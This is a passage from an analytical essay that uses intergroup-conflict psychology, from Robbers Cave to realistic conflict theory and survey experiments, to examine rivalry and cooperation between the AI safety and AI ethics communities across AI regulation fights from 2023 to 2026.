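Platow and Hunter (2014), in *Necessarily collectivistic*, defend the camps and regard the 1953 one as informative. They argue that the boys' early friendships made them feel they belonged to one group, so they experienced the later contests as friendly. In 1954 the boys had no such ties, and hostility grew. This is plausible, but the 1949 camp counts against it as a full explanation. Those boys had also made friends with boys who were later put in the other group, and they became enemies anyway. Earlier friendships may make hostility less likely without preventing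 it.

### Repeating the camp in Lebanon and with scouts

The psychologist Lutfy Diab repeated the experiment in Lebanon with 18 boys from Beirut. Each of the two groups, the Blue Ghosts and the Red Genies, contained five Christians and four Muslims. According to the brief summary in *Realistic conflict theory (RCT)*, a set of study notes, fighting soon broke out between the Blues and the Reds rather than between the religions. Both groups had the same religious mix, so religion cannot explain why the boys split this way. Camp groups only days old had become more important to them than one of the main divisions in their society. This supports Sherif's account of how hostility can start, but the study adds only one more pair of groups and does not show how hostility ends.

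*A Critical Test of the Sherifs' Robber's Cave Experiments* (Tyerman and Spencer, 1983) studied scouts at a camp in England who already knew one another well. Solidarity within the groups fell, although Sherif's account predicts that rivalry will draw the members of each group closer together. Relations between the groups varied with who was in them and how motivated they were. But the scouts responded to appeals for cooperation between groups largely as Sherif's theory predicts. Platow and Hunter report that the competition stayed more friendly than hostile, as it had in 1953.

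The scouts belonged to existing groups that differed in ways the researchers had not controlled, so it is harder to say what caused the results than it would be with matched strangers. The study is also more realistic, because few rival groups outside a laboratory consist of people who have never met. AI safety and AI ethics researchers resemble the scouts more than the Rattlers and Eagles in this respect, since many have worked on papers in both fields. If acquaintance softens rivalry among researchers, as it seems to have done among the scouts, competition would turn the two communities against each other less easily than Robbers Cave suggests.

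### Contact always came first

The order of events is the most serious problem with using Robbers Cave as a guide to reconciliation. The boys met without a joint task first and worked on joint tasks afterwards. No pair of groups went through the stages in the opposite order or went through only one of them.

Several explanations therefore fit the same result. The joint tasks may have reconciled the boys, as Sherif believed. The seven meetings may have let the boys get used to one another, with the benefit appearing only later. Tempers may have cooled with time, since the meetings began less than three days after the final raid. A contact theorist could also argue that the boys simply needed more time together, since the meetings without a joint task filled parts of a day and a half, while the period of joint tasks lasted about four days and included shared swims, meals, songs and a long truck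 ride.

The researchers took no ratings between the last meeting and the first joint task, so the figures cover the whole stage and cannot separate the effect of contact from that of the joint tasks. The evidence that contact failed and joint tasks succeeded comes from the observers' notes, which describe the boys' behaviour in detail but were written by people who expected that outcome.

Some details in the notes do favour Sherif's reading. A day without competition did not calm the Eagles. The groups spent almost all of the day after the tournament apart, yet when the Rattlers hiked past, the Eagles thought it was another raid. At the water tank, boys who had thrown food at each other over lunch were working together by late afternoon. Time and familiarity can't explain a change that quick, though they could explain much of the slower change in attitudes over the following days, when almost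 everything about the boys' situation was changing at once.

A better test would need many pairs of groups. After the same tournament, some pairs would work on joint tasks, some would spend the same number of hours together without joint tasks, and some would do neither. If only the pairs with joint tasks grew friendlier, researchers could attribute the change to the tasks.

The seven meetings were also a poor test of contact theory, because they met only one of Allport's conditions, equal status. The boys had no common goal and nothing to cooperate on, and the adults walked away. Sherif and colleagues said they meant contact in the everyday sense of attending the same dinner or lecture. Their result is a reason to be wary of relying on receptions and joint panels, but it provides little evidence about groups working together under favorable conditions.

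### What survives the criticism

The 1953 camp and the scouts show that competition does not always make groups hostile. The 1954 camp also did not prove that joint tasks reconcile groups better than an equal amount of friendly contact. It is harder to dismiss what observers saw at the water tank, where the boys cooperated before they liked each other and went back to fighting once the task was done. Sherif's prediction about cooperation therefore has stronger support than his prediction about reduced hostility.

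If the same held for AI safety and AI ethics researchers, they could work together on a bill while still distrusting each other, and one successful campaign would do little to change what they thought of each other. This is an inference from a study of 11-year-old boys at a camp, and Sherif and colleagues cautioned that the quarrels of boys this age are unlike the "grim and lasting problems" that can divide adults.

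Even if every other criticism fails, the experiment's design limits the comparison with AI safety and AI ethics. The staff tried to make peace only after the tournament had ended and the Eagles had won the knives, so Sherif and colleagues never tested whether joint tasks can reduce hostility while groups are still competing for a prize. AI safety and AI ethics researchers would have to cooperate under that harder condition wherever they continue to compete for the same grants, posts and public attention.

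## Competition over resources as a cause of hostility

At Robbers Cave, the two groups competed for prizes that only one of them could win. AI safety and AI ethics researchers also want many of the same things, such as grants and legislators' attention, but it is less clear that one community can gain only at the other's expense. Realistic conflict theory predicts hostility between them only if this is the case, or if they believe it is.

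### Real and perceived competition

Sherif held that how groups treat each other depends on the relations between them and cannot be deduced from how members behave within their own group. In 1965 the psychologist Donald Campbell named this approach "realistic group conflict theory", and he and the anthropologist Robert LeVine developed it further in 1972. *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict* (Tajfel and Turner, 1979) quotes Campbell's statement of its central hypothesis, that "real conflict of group interests causes intergroup conflict". A textbook chapter, *Realistic Group Conflict Theory*, illustrates it with two groups foraging for food. The theory predicts friendly relations if there is enough for both, which makes their similar goals compatible, and tension if there is too little.

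The strictest form of the theory also implies that groups with nothing to compete for will not be hostile. Brewer's *Ingroup love or outgroup hate* traces this version to the sociologist William Graham Sumner, who argued in 1906 that scarcity produced both loyalty within groups and aggression between them. Experiments in which people favour their own group without any competition count against this strict version. The weaker claim, that competition is one of several causes of hostility, has much better support.

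Campbell wrote of real conflicts of interest, but later psychologists extended the theory to imagined ones. McKenzie and Twose, in *Applications and Extensions of Realistic Conflict Theory*, cite a 1983 study by the sociologist Lawrence Bobo of why White Americans opposed busing, the policy of sending children to schools outside their neighbourhoods to integrate the schools. Bobo found that feeling threatened by Black Americans predicted opposition far better than general dislike or a belief in segregation did. Other researchers disputed the analysis, and a survey of this kind can't show whether feeling threatened makes people hostile or being hostile makes them quicker to see a threat.

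Laboratory experiments are better evidence of cause because the experimenters decide who competes. McKenzie and Twose describe a 1978 experiment in which pairs of groups either competed or worked independently, wearing similar or different uniforms. Members liked the other group least when the groups had competed in different uniforms.

Competition can make people hostile when it threatens their group, even if it doesn't threaten them personally. *Competition over resources leads to intergroup conflict* (2012), a literature review by START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, covers threats to a group's interests as well as threats to individuals. An ethics professor with a secure post could therefore resent the growth of AI safety on behalf of younger colleagues.

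The remedy depends on whether a loss is real or only perceived. If ethics researchers wrongly believe that safety research is taking their funding, accurate figures might calm them, but if they are right, only dividing the money differently would help.

### A fixed pool and a growing pool

Suppose a group of funders spends $100 million a year on the social effects of AI and divides it equally between safety and ethics. Safety researchers then publish an alarming result, and the funders raise safety's share to 60%. The effect on ethics researchers depends on whether the total also changes.

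| Situation | Total | Safety receives | Ethics receives | Change for ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the result | $100 million | $50 million | $50 million | |
| The total stays fixed | $100 million | $60 million | $40 million | −$10 million |
| The total grows by 25% | $125 million | $75 million | $50 million | None |
| The total grows by 50% | $150 million | $90 million | $60 million | +$10 million |

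Suppose a safety result reduces the ethics share of the two fields' combined funding from 50% to 40%. If the total is fixed, every dollar that safety gains is a dollar that ethics loses, and the theory predicts hostility. If the total grows by 50%, ethics researchers have more money than before and a reason to welcome the next safety result. The prediction changes at 25% growth, where ethics funding stays the same. In general, a field whose share shrinks still gains money if the total grows by a factor greater than the field's old share divided by its new one, here 0.5 / 0.4 = 1.25. The same reasoning applies to safety researchers if a scandal over biased hiring software draws new money and most of it goes to ethics.

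This reasoning applies to money but not to rank. In the last row, ethics researchers have $10 million more than before, but they have gone from having as much as safety researchers to having $30 million less. If they care about which field is bigger or more respected, they have lost, and growth will not change that while their share stays at 40%. McKenzie and Twose note that sociologists have found unequal distribution divisive even when resources are abundant.

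Psychologists disagree about whether status is a scarce resource. According to Tajfel and Turner, realistic conflict theorists treat it as one, like wealth or power. Tajfel and Turner themselves see status as the outcome of comparison between groups. They distinguish realistic competition, over things that groups want for their own sake, from social competition, in which groups try to outdo each other. They find the two nearly impossible to tell apart in most natural settings. For example, a large grant pays salaries and also shows whose work is valued.

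Even a pool that doubles over five years is fixed on the day a committee chooses between two applications, so researchers can experience a series of contests with winners and losers while both fields expand.

### Money, jobs and places on the agenda

Philanthropic funding for both communities seems to have grown. In November 2023, a few months after the extinction statement, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms and its effects on the public. In October 2025, ten foundations pledged $500 million. The main funder of AI safety is a separate organisation with its own priorities, so money it withheld from safety would probably not go to ethics. Direct competition is more likely where one body funds both, such as a government research council, a university or an AI company.

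By Manifund's estimate, Coefficient Giving alone gave AI safety about four times as much in 2025 as the foundations' pledge provides per year, and only part of that pledge is for AI ethics. Ethics researchers can therefore gain funding and still fall behind safety researchers, as in the last row of the table.

Jobs are closer to a fixed prize, because only one person can fill a post. A company with the budget for one more researcher may have to choose between someone who audits products for bias and someone who tests models for deception. But the number of posts grows with funding, and researchers who have worked in both fields could apply for either kind. These researchers may see a new safety post as an opportunity, while directors of ethics groups could see it as a loss because they are competing for the same staff. No one seems to have counted the vacancies in the two fields, so the balance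 between these effects is unknown.

Groups may or may not have to compete for places on policy agendas. A single law can cover many harms, and President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement as well as safety tests for the most capable models. A meeting has room for fewer subjects. At the summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park days later, three of the four roundtables on risk concerned subjects related to catastrophe. The organisers said that other national and international forums were better suited to present harms, but that did little for people who wanted to be at this meeting.

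Removing catastrophe from the agenda would not necessarily make room for AI ethics either. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the UK House of Lords called fears for human existence exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers from near-term security risks, including cyberattacks, terrorist content, disinformation and child sexual abuse material. Most of these risks are far from the usual subjects of AI ethics, such as unfair automated decisions.

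### The claim that catastrophe distracts from present harm

The best-known complaint against AI safety is that a focus on unlikely catastrophes diverts finite talent, funding and attention from harms that already fall mainly on marginalized people. Roytburg and Miller call this the Distraction Argument. They describe the result of this diversion as "deferred justice", because society puts off fairness until it has dealt with speculative risks. The editors of *Nature* took this position in 2023 and urged people to stop discussing "tomorrow's AI doomsday", according to *Big bang, low bar*, which replies to them.

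The complaint holds only if attention to catastrophic risk reduces attention to the present harms of AI. The fact that attention is finite does not establish this, because a newspaper with limited space could drop an article on house prices, rather than one on biased algorithms, to make room for one on extinction.

Häggström's alternative is that safety and ethics belong to a larger field concerned with the consequences of AI. Attention to safety may convince people that the larger field matters, and ethics gains too if enough of the new interest spills over. Which effect is larger is an empirical question. Häggström cites a preliminary study in which Erich Grunewald examined several measures of attention and resources for AI ethics after the two open letters of 2023. Most of these measures rose during the rest of that year. But ChatGPT had made the public more interested in everything about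 AI, so ethics might have gained even more without the warnings of extinction.

Some people on the safety side doubt that the complaint is about attention. They argue that hardly anyone says talk of police incompetence distracts from police corruption, since a scandal about one tends to make the public care about both. On this view, the two communities are competing for standing. Accepting that AI could cause extinction would mean conceding that the best-known people who warned of it were right and their best-known critics were wrong. Those who gave the warnings would then gain influence over other questions about AI, including the ones that matter most to the critics.

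Critics of AI safety have good answers to the argument that worry about extinction draws more attention to AI as a whole. Police incompetence and police corruption are both real, but many ethics researchers think that extinction from AI is a fantasy. If the public began to blame police misconduct on demonic possession, a reformer could reasonably call this a distraction even if it brought more reporters to the subject. Critics also worry more about particular decisions than about the total amount of interest, since extra articles about AI would not make up for a law aimed at the wrong problem. Joy Buolamwini, the founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, argued in October 2023 that people who minimize existing harms in favour of hypothetical ones shift the flow of resources and legislative attention.

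Incomplete quotation can make the competition between the two sides look more total than it is. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that being replaced by smarter machines was a more serious threat than bias and discrimination, but he also said that those problems are "happening now and need to be confronted urgently". Häggström criticizes Gebru and Torres for leaving out these words when they quoted the sentence. The shortened version suggests that Hinton would ignore bias and discrimination, whereas the full sentence only ranks them as less serious.

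### What the survey experiments found

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such narratives distract the public from those harms. They ran three preregistered online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. They assigned participants to read five news headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, or to a control group that read nothing. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the headlines would differ in subject but not in tone.

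Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be. If reading about extinction distracts people from immediate risks, those who read about it should rate those risks lower than the control group did. The table shows the estimated effects. The adjusted P value is the probability of a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of tests.

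| Rating of immediate risks | Experiment | Scale | Effect of existential-risk headlines | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
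| Impact | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven estimates are positive, the opposite direction from a distraction effect, but only one is clearly distinguishable from zero. The headlines did raise ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm, by 0.28 points on the five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. In the third experiment, people in every group considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

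The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in perceived impact, which narrowly missed the usual threshold of 0.05 after correction. It did not recur in the larger third experiment, where the reported P value implies a confidence interval of about −0.2 to +0.4, which excludes a fall that large. But the experiments also differed in design. Half of the people in the second were British, and each person rated one statement per type of risk instead of all of them. The earlier result may be due to chance or to these differences.

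In an earlier experiment by Daniel Friedrich, which Häggström cites, people who had first read about AI safety concerns showed more support for addressing problems in AI ethics. This is further evidence against the claim that AI safety distracts from AI ethics. Extinction also doesn't seem to hold the public's attention for long. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns based on it have not produced sustained mobilization, and that concern rises more when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health.

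These results concern what people think after reading, and attention can be scarce in other ways. A participant can raise every rating at once, but a legislator with time for one hearing or a foundation with one grant left has to choose. In the first two experiments, Hoes and Gilardi also asked for rankings, which do force a choice, but they base their conclusion about distraction on the ratings. Because they chose what everyone read, they could not test whether editors who publish more about extinction publish less about bias.

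In the University of Zurich's press release (2025), Hoes says cautiously that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes further and concludes that the distraction claim "simply is not true". The experiments make one version of that claim unlikely, namely that members of the public stop caring about present harms when they hear about extinction. It is still unknown whether legislators, funders and editors give present harms less attention for this reason, and most of the practical complaints from AI ethics are about these groups.

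### Is the losing side more hostile?

Realistic conflict theory predicts that a group that loses a contest will be hostile to the winner. According to Tajfel and Turner, this is because the losers have missed a reward and have dealt with the winners only in conflict. The prediction fits AI ethics researchers, who often describe themselves as losing attention and money to AI safety. They also write a larger share of confrontational papers, and Häggström found that calls for the other side to step back come mostly from them.

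The test is still weak, because no one has measured whether the researchers who feel most threatened are also the most hostile. The same statements often serve as evidence of both threat and hostility, since someone who says that safety research takes all the attention is expressing both a sense of loss and a grievance. The theory's best-known experiment, Robbers Cave, also fits only partly. The Eagles won the tournament, yet around its end they rated the Rattlers more harshly than the Rattlers rated them, perhaps because the Rattlers had just taken the Eagles' prizes.

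Losers are not always hostile. Tajfel and Turner point out that in several experiments, losing groups accepted the result or even thought better of the winners, and suggest that this happens when the losers consider the contest fair. This may matter for AI ethics, because many of its researchers do not regard AI safety's success as fair. They attribute it to wealthy donors and to companies that benefit when people think their products are immensely powerful. If this perceived unfairness is the source of the hostility, a larger budget for ethics would reduce it less than the worked example suggests.

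Other explanations do not involve losing at all:

- **Disbelief.** A researcher who thinks that catastrophic risk is imaginary will object to spending on it even if the budget for AI ethics is secure.
- **Politics.** Häggström suggests that researchers who see society mainly as a conflict between privileged and marginalized groups find it hard to make sense of a risk that would kill everyone alike. Häggström calls this speculative, and it comes from someone on the other side.
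- **Habit.** Häggström also suggests that speakers who often begin talks by dismissing science fiction may come to believe that AI safety is silly.
- **Academic training.** Ethics researchers draw on disciplines in which criticizing another group's assumptions is a normal research contribution, while many safety researchers write technical papers with little room for it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list the fields' disciplines and their sources of funding among the possible causes of tension that researchers have yet to study.

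A survey could test some of these explanations against the theory by asking members of both communities whether their field is gaining or losing, whether they consider the division of resources fair, how likely they think a catastrophe is, and how they regard the other community. If a sense of losing predicted hostility among people with the same view of the risk, competition would be the better explanation. Otherwise, disbelief or politics would be more plausible.

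The theory also predicts that AI safety researchers will become more hostile when they believe they are losing, for example if a government closed its safety programme and moved the money to research on discrimination. If they stayed friendly while their budgets shrank, something other than competition would have to explain why ethics researchers have been more hostile.

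## Superordinate goals and the fights over AI regulation

AI safety and AI ethics researchers can compete for grants and attention and still need each other for something else, which is likely to be legislation. Many people in both communities want binding rules for AI companies, and neither community has much political power of its own. Between 2023 and 2026, groups from both took part in several legislative fights, often on the same side, though Sherif would not have considered that enough to reconcile them.

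### The four conditions

Sherif's definition of a superordinate goal and his predictions about its effects give four conditions:

- **Both groups find the goal compelling.** Sherif wanted problems that were immediate and that no one could ignore, such as a meal to prepare when everyone was hungry.
- **Neither group can reach it alone.** If one group could manage without the other, it would have no reason to put up with it.
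- **Reaching it takes joint work.** Members have to coordinate with each other and not just contribute from a distance.
- **There is a series of such goals.** Sherif expected the effect on hostility to accumulate over several joint efforts.

A shared goal meets only the first condition. For example, suppose a bill needs 11 votes in a committee of 21. If a trade union can persuade 12 members, neither research community is needed, and passing the bill is only a goal they share. Now suppose there is no union, safety groups can persuade seven members, and ethics groups can persuade six others. Each community needs the other, but each can lobby its own contacts, so they can win without speaking to each other. They have to work together only if some members refuse to vote for any text unless both communities have endorsed it.

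Mutual dependence is also harder to see in politics than at a summer camp. The boys at Robbers Cave could watch the truck move when both groups pulled the rope. Lobbyists can rarely tell whose letter changed a senator's vote, so two groups may need each other without knowing it, or each may believe it won alone. Either way, they would have less reason to think better of each other.

### When a joint effort fails

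The joint tasks at Robbers Cave all succeeded, so the study could not show whether the boys' attitudes improved because they had worked together or because they had succeeded. The difference matters for legislation because most bills fail. In *The Effect of Types of Previous Interaction and Success of Combined Effort*, Worchel (1973) described an experiment on this question, conducted with Virginia Andreoli and Robert Folger. The three psychologists published it in a journal in 1977.

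They recruited 494 students at the University of North Carolina and tested them in sessions of eight to twelve. In each session they randomly divided the students into a Red and a Blue group, which worked on two tasks, such as making words from the letters of "industriously". Some pairs of groups competed for a prize of 50 cents per person, some cooperated for it, and some worked independently. The experimenters then combined the two groups for two more tasks, including writing a slogan for a toothpaste, and promised everyone 50 cents for each success. They told half of the combined groups that they had succeeded at both tasks and the other half that they had failed at both, regardless of how well they had done.

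After each phase, the students rated how much they liked every other person in the session, from 1 (like very much) to 31 (dislike very much). The table shows the average ratings they gave members of the other group. The ratings before the joint tasks are calculated from the final ratings and the reported changes.

| Earlier relationship | Result of joint tasks | Dislike before | Dislike after | Change |
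|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competed | Success | 16.5 | 10.3 | −6.2 |
| Competed | Failure | 16.9 | 19.4 | +2.5 |
| Worked independently | Success | 12.8 | 9.9 | −2.9 |
| Worked independently | Failure | 12.1 | 10.4 | −1.7 |
| Cooperated | Success | 12.2 | 9.4 | −2.8 |
| Cooperated | Failure | 11.7 | 9.0 | −2.7 |

Dislike grew only among groups that had competed earlier and then failed together. The other groups that failed still liked each other more after the joint tasks than before. Success had its largest effect on former competitors, whose ratings ended up close to those of groups that had never competed. The students' choices of friends followed the same pattern. When asked to name the three people in the room they would most like as friends, former competitors named an average of 1.25 people from the other group after success and 0.22 after failure.

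Worchel, Andreoli and Folger suggested that former competitors already thought badly of each other and so were ready to blame each other when something went wrong, while groups on good terms turned to each other for comfort. The experiment did not test this explanation, but it is good evidence that success or failure itself mattered, because the experimenters decided at random which groups would fail.

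*Determinants of the Effect of Intergroup Cooperation on Intergroup Attraction* (Worchel, Axsom and colleagues, 1978) describes a later experiment in which cooperation again increased liking except when former competitors failed. Liking after cooperation was also lower when the two groups wore different uniforms.

The students were strangers who had competed for small change for about half an hour, so the size of these effects is a poor guide to how strongly researchers with years of grievances would react. But if AI safety and AI ethics researchers react in the same direction as the former competitors, a joint campaign that loses could leave them more hostile than before. Worchel, Andreoli and Folger speculated that failure might even bring groups closer if it came after earlier successes had reduced their hostility, but they did not test this.

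### General-purpose AI in the EU AI Act, 2023

The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act regulated AI mainly by its use, with strict rules for areas such as hiring, credit and policing. It contained little about general-purpose models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, which customers can adapt to many uses. People in both communities wanted the law to cover the companies that build these models.

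On the safety side, the Future of Life Institute began lobbying for this in 2021. In April 2023, a few weeks after the quarrel over the institute's pause letter, ethics researchers made the same demand in a policy brief. They came from organisations including the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru founded. The brief, signed by more than 50 experts and organisations, argued that harm can begin with the training data and that developers should not be able to pass responsibility to their customers with a legal disclaimer. Safety advocates put more weight on the dangers of increasingly capable models.

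In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct instead of binding rules for general-purpose AI models, but EU negotiators agreed on binding rules in December. Under the AI Act, every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, and providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them for dangers, reduce those dangers and report serious incidents. The law presumes systemic risk when a model's training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The AI safety and AI ethics communities could therefore each find something they had asked for in the final text.

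Both communities found this goal compelling, but their best-known campaigns for it ran in parallel. It is impossible to tell whether either campaign was necessary, since the European Parliament had voted for rules on such models in June and had its own reasons to defend them. Gebru and the Future of Life Institute were asking for much the same change in European law during the same weeks that they were quarrelling in public, so they evidently did not have to make peace to pursue a shared goal.

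### California's SB 1047, 2024

SB 1047 would have applied to developers of AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. They would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. The state could have sued them over catastrophes such as mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack.

In California, organisations can formally sponsor a bill, meaning they help develop and promote it. SB 1047 had three sponsors. One was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had published the extinction statement. Another was Encode Justice, now called Encode, a youth organisation that started in 2020 by opposing the use of algorithms in bail decisions and later took up catastrophic risk. The third, Economic Security California Action, campaigns on economic inequality and was interested in the bill's plan for a public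 computing cluster. The sponsors' interests extended well beyond AI safety, but none of the three was an AI ethics research institute.

Another bill in the same session, AB 2930, dealt with discrimination by automated decision tools, which was closer to the concerns of AI ethics. Some organisations with an interest in AI ethics were wary of SB 1047. Mozilla, whose foundation had helped to write the European brief, warned that SB 1047 could harm open-source development.

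AB 2930 died in the state senate at the end of August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 a month later. Newsom objected that SB 1047 regulated models based on their cost and size, regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. Ethics researchers had long made a similar point, that harm depends on where a system is used. A bill that covered both large models and high-risk uses might have been harder to reject on this ground. But large technology companies and several prominent Democrats also opposed SB 1047, so support from AI ethics researchers might not have saved it.

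The sponsors of SB 1047 had to work together, and the bill failed. But the case does not test Worchel's result, because AI ethics researchers as a group had never joined the effort and so had no defeat to blame on partners.

### The moratorium on state AI laws, 2025

In May 2025, Republicans in the House of Representatives added a clause to a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. Both communities had a strong reason to fight the clause, because it covered AI models and automated decision systems and so threatened laws on catastrophic risk as well as laws against biased hiring software.

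AI safety and AI ethics groups were among the roughly 140 organisations that signed NCLC's *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), a letter dated 19 May that lists the campaign group Demand Progress first. (Preemption means that a federal law overrides state laws.) The signatories included DAIR, Encode, Data & Society, which is a research institute that studies the social effects of technology, and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that works on catastrophic risk among other subjects. Most of the letter is about discrimination, chatbots that harm children, and deepfakes, but the signatories also warned of cyberattacks and biological weapons. They expected to disagree about other parts of the budget bill, but wrote that "when it comes to this provision, we are united".

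DAIR and Encode signed the same letter two years after the letters of 2023, which is notable. But signing a letter takes little joint work, since a few people can write the text and collect the names by email. Nothing in the letter indicates that staff from DAIR and Encode ever spoke.

Other campaigns ran at the same time. In June, more than 50 civil rights organisations, led by the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, sent senators a separate letter, according to Axios' *Civil rights groups urge Congress to oppose AI moratorium* (2025). The Leadership Conference had also signed the letter of 19 May. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, led another letter with Encode, the Young People's Alliance and ARI.

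Encode and three partners led another letter, which Senator Marsha Blackburn's office posted on its website. They wrote about children, scams against the elderly and deepfakes of creative artists. Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, then played a decisive part by withdrawing on 30 June from a compromise that would have kept a shorter moratorium. Early the next morning, the Senate removed the whole clause by 99 votes to 1.

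The vote of 99 to 1 suggests that neither community was indispensable. The margin may exaggerate how easy the victory was, because many senators changed their position only after the compromise collapsed. But the opponents also included state attorneys general, governors, trade unions, musicians and parents' groups, who might well have won without any AI safety or AI ethics organisation. The two communities shared a compelling goal and took part in the same campaign, but there is no sign that they needed each other.

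### The fight over federal preemption, 2026

The most important fight of 2026 was again about preemption, but this time the sponsors offered federal rules in exchange. Supporters of preemption had also tried in November 2025, through the annual defence bill. Tech Oversight Project's *Zombie AI Preemption Resurrects Despite Near-Universal Opposition* (2025) announced that the coalition behind the 99–1 vote was "already fighting back", and Congress dropped the clause in December. Days later, President Trump signed an executive order creating a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

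In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have required the largest developers to disclose more about their models, and barred states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI. States could still have regulated how people use it.

More than 100 organisations signed Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), dated 18 June. They included AI Now, Data & Society and the Alliance for Secure AI, a group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. The signatories argued that development cannot be separated from use. A company that must stop its model from helping to build a bioweapon has to change how it trains the model, as does a company that must stop an algorithm from denying loans by race. This argument gave the two communities a common interest in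 law, because the same legal distinction threatened the rules that each of them wanted.

Encode and ARI did not sign this letter, but they were not on the other side. MacKenzie reports in *Over 200 State Lawmakers Call on Congress to Oppose Great American AI* that they worked with Public Citizen, Demand Progress and others to gather thousands of petitions from voters in Massachusetts, Trahan's home state. A petition drive takes more coordination than a letter, so this is one of the clearest cases of joint work in these fights. However, Public Citizen and Demand Progress are general campaign groups, and MacKenzie names no AI ethics research institute among the organisers.

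The sponsors then rewrote the draft and on 23 July introduced the FRONTIER Act, which applies only to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. It would require them to publish safety frameworks, submit to independent audits and report serious incidents. It would also bar states from adding obligations of these kinds, but leave them free to legislate on child safety, privacy and consumer protection.

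This change made the communities' interests diverge. The state laws still at risk were now mainly those on catastrophic risk, and the federal rules offered in return covered the same subject. Several groups close to AI safety welcomed the bill. In *Broad Coalition Lauds Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, a press release from Lori Trahan's office, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI calls it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", and Nathan Calvin of Encode calls it "very much a step in the right direction". The release quotes people from nine organisations, none of them an AI ethics research institute. A sponsor's press release leaves out critics, so it cannot show how many ethics researchers opposed the bill, but Trahan's office had good reason to include a prominent supporter from AI ethics if it had one.

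Civil rights groups had already complained in June that the draft did nothing about discrimination. "Leaving civil rights behind is unacceptable," Alejandra Montoya-Boyer of the Leadership Conference said in Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026). The narrower bill did not threaten state civil rights laws in the same way, but it added no federal ones.

The reactions did not divide neatly between safety and ethics. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) still wanted changes to the preemption clause and protection for whistleblowers, according to its release *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*. The consumer group Public Knowledge, which had signed the May 2025 letter and opposed the June 2026 draft, came to support the bill, according to a second release from Trahan's office, *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act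 "the best proposal (so far)"*.

Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 19 November Trahan released a summary of a new version, which would preserve state laws stronger than the federal one. The signatories of the June letter had asked for a federal minimum of this kind, although they also wanted it to be strong. By 29 November, Trahan still had not released the full text.

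### The proposal to ban superintelligence

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a second, even more ambitious bill, which would outlaw AI systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place. Under the bill, people who break the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, according to the official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

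Many safety researchers find the goal compelling, although some would prefer regulation to a ban. It is a poor candidate for a superordinate goal, because ethics researchers who regard superintelligence as a fantasy have little reason to work on outlawing it. Some of them might support the pause for other reasons, such as slowing down companies they already distrust. But the official summary does not mention discrimination, workers' rights or any other established concern of AI ethics.

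Another bill combines the two sets of concerns. Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed to stop the construction of AI data centres until Congress passes a law that protects working families, privacy, civil rights and "the future of humanity". Each community could find its own cause in this list, which makes the bill a shared goal. It would be a superordinate goal only if the communities needed each other to achieve it.

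### How the fights compare

The table applies the first three conditions to each fight. "Unclear" means that the public record does not settle the matter.

| Fight | Main task | Compelling to both? | Did each need the other? | Did the two communities work jointly? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose AI in the EU, 2023 | Shaping a law | Yes | Unclear | Mostly in parallel | Binding rules |
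| SB 1047, 2024 | Drafting | Mainly to AI safety | Unclear | No; safety groups worked with other partners | Vetoed |
| State-law moratorium, 2025 | Blocking | Yes | Probably not | Joint letter, parallel campaigns | Removed, 99–1 |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Blocking | Yes | Unclear | Joint letter; petition drive without ethics institutes | Sponsors narrowed it |
| FRONTIER Act, from July 2026 | Drafting | More to AI safety | Unclear | No clear sign | Unresolved |
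| Superintelligence ban, 2026 | Passing a new ban | Mainly to AI safety | Unclear | No clear sign | Not law |

None of the fights clearly meets all three conditions. The moratorium and the June draft come closest, but even there the joint work was slight or did not include ethics researchers' own institutes. The missing evidence is mostly about whether one community needed the other. To show that it did, someone would have to find legislators who changed their votes because both communities had asked, for example by interviewing congressional staff.

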